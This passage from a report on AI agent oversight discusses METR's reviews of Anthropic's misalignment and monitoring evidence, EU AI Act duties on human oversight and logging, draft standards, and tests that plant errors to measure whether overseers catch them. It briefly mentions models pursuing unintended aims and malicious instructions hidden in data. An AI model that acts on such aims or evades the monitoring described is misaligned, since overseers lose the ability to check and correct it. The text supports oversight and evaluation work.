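Anyone can relabel released traces, but rerunning a simulation or planting faults in it requires a working copy, including the same models. Comparing a simulation with deployment requires records that usually only the company has. Full release isn't always possible. The workers in Cairo allowed their messages to be published only with redactions, and Zhan and colleagues protected privacy by reducing their camera images to brightness measurements and deleting the images. Outsiders can therefore recalculate the *SimVerity* results but can't check the measurements against the images.

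When only selected outsiders have access, the public has to rely on their judgement. One example, which doesn't involve a simulated company, is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October. It assesses Anthropic's argument that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend.

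METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. METR called Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version could therefore have judged the monitoring more favourably, with no way to find out why METR disagreed.

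Jurkovic and colleagues also had limited access, working only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge the company's argument but not check it against the underlying records. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or block its publication. It made no redactions, and METR says its own conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's review.

METR saw much more evidence for two documents it published in November than it had in October. This gave it a better basis for its conclusions, but the public could see less of that evidence. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of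 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Reviewers of a simulation could do the same, and also state who chose the evidence and who could block publication. Companies have fewer reasons to keep a simulation secret, since its customers are usually invented. If a company still wants to protect its code, it could let an outside tester come to its premises, plant faults, and publish how many could be found from the log.

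## What do laws and standards require, and can compliance be measured?

METR could review Anthropic's evidence only because the company agreed to share it. A law can require companies to keep such evidence and show it to inspectors. The European Union's AI Act will do this for "high-risk" AI systems. The Act does not define "agent", and whether a system is high-risk depends on what people use it for, not on how it works. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, while an agent with the same design that summarises meeting notes only has to meet transparency rules.

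### When the duties apply

Three articles of the Act bear directly on oversight: Article 12 on record-keeping, Article 14 on human oversight and Article 26 on deployers, the organisations that use a system. None of them applies yet. Many companies had expected to comply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duties because technical standards and national arrangements were late. The new dates are:

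- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Guides from before the change, such as IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, still give 2 August 2026.

A system on the market before its compliance date is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that launches a recruitment agent in November 2027 and gives it a new model in 2028 could therefore face a dispute over whether the new model is a significant change. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

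Other laws take effect sooner. In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority confirmed that the organisation that deploys an agent and decides why it processes personal data remains legally responsible, however autonomous the agent is. EU countries must also adopt new product liability rules by 9 December 2026. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), these rules include duties to disclose evidence and let a court presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. A supplier may therefore need a usable trace in court before the AI Act requires one.

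### What Article 14 leaves without a number

Article 14 applies first to the provider. This is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider must design the system so that "natural persons" can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Natural persons are humans, so an automated check doesn't count. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, lists five things the overseer must be able to do.

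| What the overseer must be able to do | What has no number |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The share of anomalies to detect, and how soon |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | How much over-reliance is acceptable |
| Interpret its output correctly | How often the interpretation may be wrong |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | How long a reversal may take |
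| Intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop | How quickly it must stop |

Article 14 requires even these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". It sets a number only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* interprets Article 14 as requiring a human who can override the system, not just one who is present. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could override the planted command, but most approved it. Without a minimum detection rate, it is unclear whether a product with that record would count as "effectively overseen".

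*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises Article 14 for assuming that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. In the customer-list example, nobody could have recalled the 400 emails. Nannini and colleagues reply, in effect, that the right kind of oversight depends on the risk. Article 14 doesn't require approval before every action, but reviewing actions afterwards isn't enough if an irreversible one would leave an unacceptable risk. This reading is sensible, but it leaves the provider to make the first judgement about which risks are acceptable. Nannini and colleagues also cite a warning that the overseer could become a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for failures that nobody in that position could have prevented.

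### Logs, and who has to keep them

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to automatically record, throughout its lifetime, events relevant to spotting risks and substantial changes and to monitoring the system in use. *Article 12* sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: the time of each use, the database searched, the input that matched and the people who verified the result. The technical guide *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data other systems must record. It is therefore unclear whether a lender's log must name the person who approved a loan or include the messages between agents, which the investigator lacked in the mortgage example.

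According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must also keep its logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If a supplier stores an agent's log on its own servers, the deployer may have no log to keep. Unless another law requires a longer period, a log may also no longer exist if someone complains in the seventh month.

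### A chain of agents from several suppliers

In an invented example, an employment agency in Spain uses four agents to fill warehouse jobs. A planner from one supplier sends each application to a CV reader and a scoring agent from a second supplier. An emailing agent from a third supplier then rejects the unsuccessful applicants.

The agency is a deployer, but it may also be a provider. Under Article 25, a company becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or puts a system that wasn't high-risk to a high-risk use. If the supplier sold the planner for general office work, the agency may have become its provider by using it for recruitment. It would then have to meet Article 14's design duties for a product whose code it can't change. Nannini and colleagues add that several companies in a chain could become providers at the same time, so each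 has to check whether it is one.

The number of AI systems the agency has is also uncertain. According to Nannini and colleagues, a planner with three specialist agents could be one AI system or four, depending on whether the specialists are on the market separately or only internal parts. If there are four, each could pass its own assessment without anyone assessing the handovers between them.

Contracts can close some of these gaps. Article 25 requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, and the July amendments allow fines for companies that don't comply. But an agent may find a new tool during a run, such as a salary comparison website, and no contract will exist with its operator. Nannini and colleagues conclude that such operators fall almost entirely outside the Act. An older paper, OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, describes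 the dispute that can follow when an agent buys a plane ticket by mistake. The deployer and the airline could each have required a human's approval, and the user could have refused to delegate the purchase, so each can blame the others.

Compliance is also hard to prove. Nannini and colleagues write that nobody has published the evaluation tools a provider would need to show that a multi-agent system still behaves as it did in its original assessment. Part of the difficulty is the number of possible action sequences. An agent that can choose among *k* tools at each of *n* steps has kⁿ possible sequences, so ten tools and eight steps give 100 million. A provider can test only a tiny fraction of these before release.

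Most providers of Annex III systems will also assess their own compliance, because only biometric systems need an outside assessor. However, national authorities can demand documentation and source code. For the systems it supervises, the EU's AI Office can order access, make companies retain data and appoint independent auditors. These powers give better access than METR had for its October review, but even with full access, an auditor needs to know what to measure and what result is good enough.

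### What the standards add

Technical standards could supply some of the missing detail. Standards are voluntary, but once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, authorities presume that companies following it meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) names two projects that are meant to guide tests of human oversight: a European "trustworthiness framework" and the international standard ISO/IEC 42105.

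AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), interim advice from Spain's AI supervisor, refers companies to a draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, which was then going to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. By May 2026, the draft's title in CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) was only "Part 1: Logging". Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, which DIN, the German standards institute, published in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) for public comment until 7 October.

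The contents list of prEN 18229-3 is closer to a measurable duty than Article 14 is. It lists sections on how quickly a person must react, on overload, and on cases where real-time intervention is technically impossible. It divides oversight into reviewing actions afterwards, responding to alerts and monitoring continuously. Another section covers testing for automation bias, but the headings don't show whether it sets a pass mark. None of the headings mentions levels of autonomy.

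| Project | Latest known status | Autonomy levels or oversight tests |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Draft, open for comment from May 2026 | Covers logging; oversight is now in part 3 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Draft, comments closed in October 2026 | A section on testing for automation bias; no heading on autonomy levels |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Draft, comments closed in February 2026 | Guidance on oversight, with no binding test |
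| ISO/IEC 22989 | Published, under revision | Levels of automation; covers terminology, not tests |
| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | Began in February 2026 | Neither, in an account from April 2026 |

Nannini and colleagues argue that ISO/IEC 42105 fits groups of agents poorly because it assumes a single system that gives a person separate outputs to review, whereas in a group most outputs go to other agents. ISO/IEC 22989 defines levels of automation, but a system's level doesn't show how well anyone oversees it. The standard's revision may add a definition of an agent.

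The US standards institute NIST is at an earlier stage. According to Nannini and colleagues, it requested comments on topics such as malicious instructions hidden in data, agents' identities and governance controls, and the request closed in March 2026. The responses may lead to a standard, but the request itself doesn't set requirements that a company could comply with.

To make up for delays, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) allowed some drafts to skip the formal vote if the public comment stage goes well. Comments from that stage are then left for the next version. A company that follows a new standard could therefore be presumed to comply with the law while known objections to that standard remain unresolved.

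### Should the law require approvals?

Some researchers and companies disagree about whether lawmakers should specify the form oversight takes. Anthropic argues that making humans approve every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that sending every action to a reviewer satisfies the letter of Article 14 but defeats its purpose.

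Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells agents, and frequent interruptions make them less useful. The evidence on approvals still supports the conclusion for routine actions. But most of Anthropic's evidence comes from coding, and the company acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before they release it. Anthropic expects that the shift from approving to monitoring may be slower or look different in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it. Its data is therefore weak evidence against requiring approval for a loan or a medical treatment.

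Others, such as the Singapore Consensus's companion report, call for human decisions only at consequential points. Spain's data protection authority has adopted a "rule of 2", under which an agent should do no more than two of the following without human oversight: process untrusted input, access sensitive data, and take autonomous action that affects individuals. The employment agency's group of agents does all three, since it reads CVs from strangers, handles their personal data and sends rejections. But the CV reader could do the first two and the emailing agent the third, so each would comply on its own. The rule therefore protects applicants only if a regulator applies it to the whole group.

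Requiring approval for selected actions is technically easy. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* explains that users of the company's apps can already let Claude read their calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues go further and argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because the risks to people rise with autonomy. Anthropic's point about friction is not a rebuttal to their argument, since a ban on full autonomy would still allow an agent to work for hours between approvals.

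Flexible rules are harder to enforce than rules that require human approval. An inspector can find out in minutes whether an agent waits for a click before it deletes a record. To find out whether people can intervene effectively, the inspector would have to plant errors and decide how many of them the overseers should catch. But companies can satisfy an approval rule with careless clicks. Lawmakers could require approval for a short list of irreversible actions and make companies report how many planted errors their reviewers catch. The reports would reveal careless approval, but they would depend on a standard test that doesn't yet exist.

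### What the employment agency could show an inspector

Suppose an inspector visits the employment agency in early 2028, when Articles 12, 14 and 26 apply to its agents, and asks for proof that its oversight works. IAPP advises deployers to have evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system and how they escalate problems, and the agency has extensive documentation of this kind.

| Question | Evidence that fits the current rules | What the rules leave undefined |
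|---|---|---|
| Who oversees the agents? | Names, training records and written authority to overrule a rejection | How many agents or applications one person may oversee |
| Do they understand the system? | The provider's instructions, and training on automation bias | How many wrong scores they must notice |
| Can they stop it? | A demonstration that the stop button brings the agents to a safe halt | How fast it must work |
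| Do they monitor it? | Dated checks, and reports of problems to the suppliers | How often they must check |
| Can the inspector trace a rejection? | At least six months of the logs that the agency controls | Whether the logs must include messages between agents and the names of approvers |
| Does the oversight work? | Any test results the agency chooses to offer | Which test to run, and what score is good enough |

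The agency could answer the last question by planting 40 clearly mistaken rejections among the real ones before any emails go out. Suppose its recruiters catch 30 of them, while recruiters at a rival agency catch ten. The result would be useful evidence, but the Act doesn't require the test or set a pass mark. Without the test, both agencies could show the inspector the same training certificates, logs and stop button.
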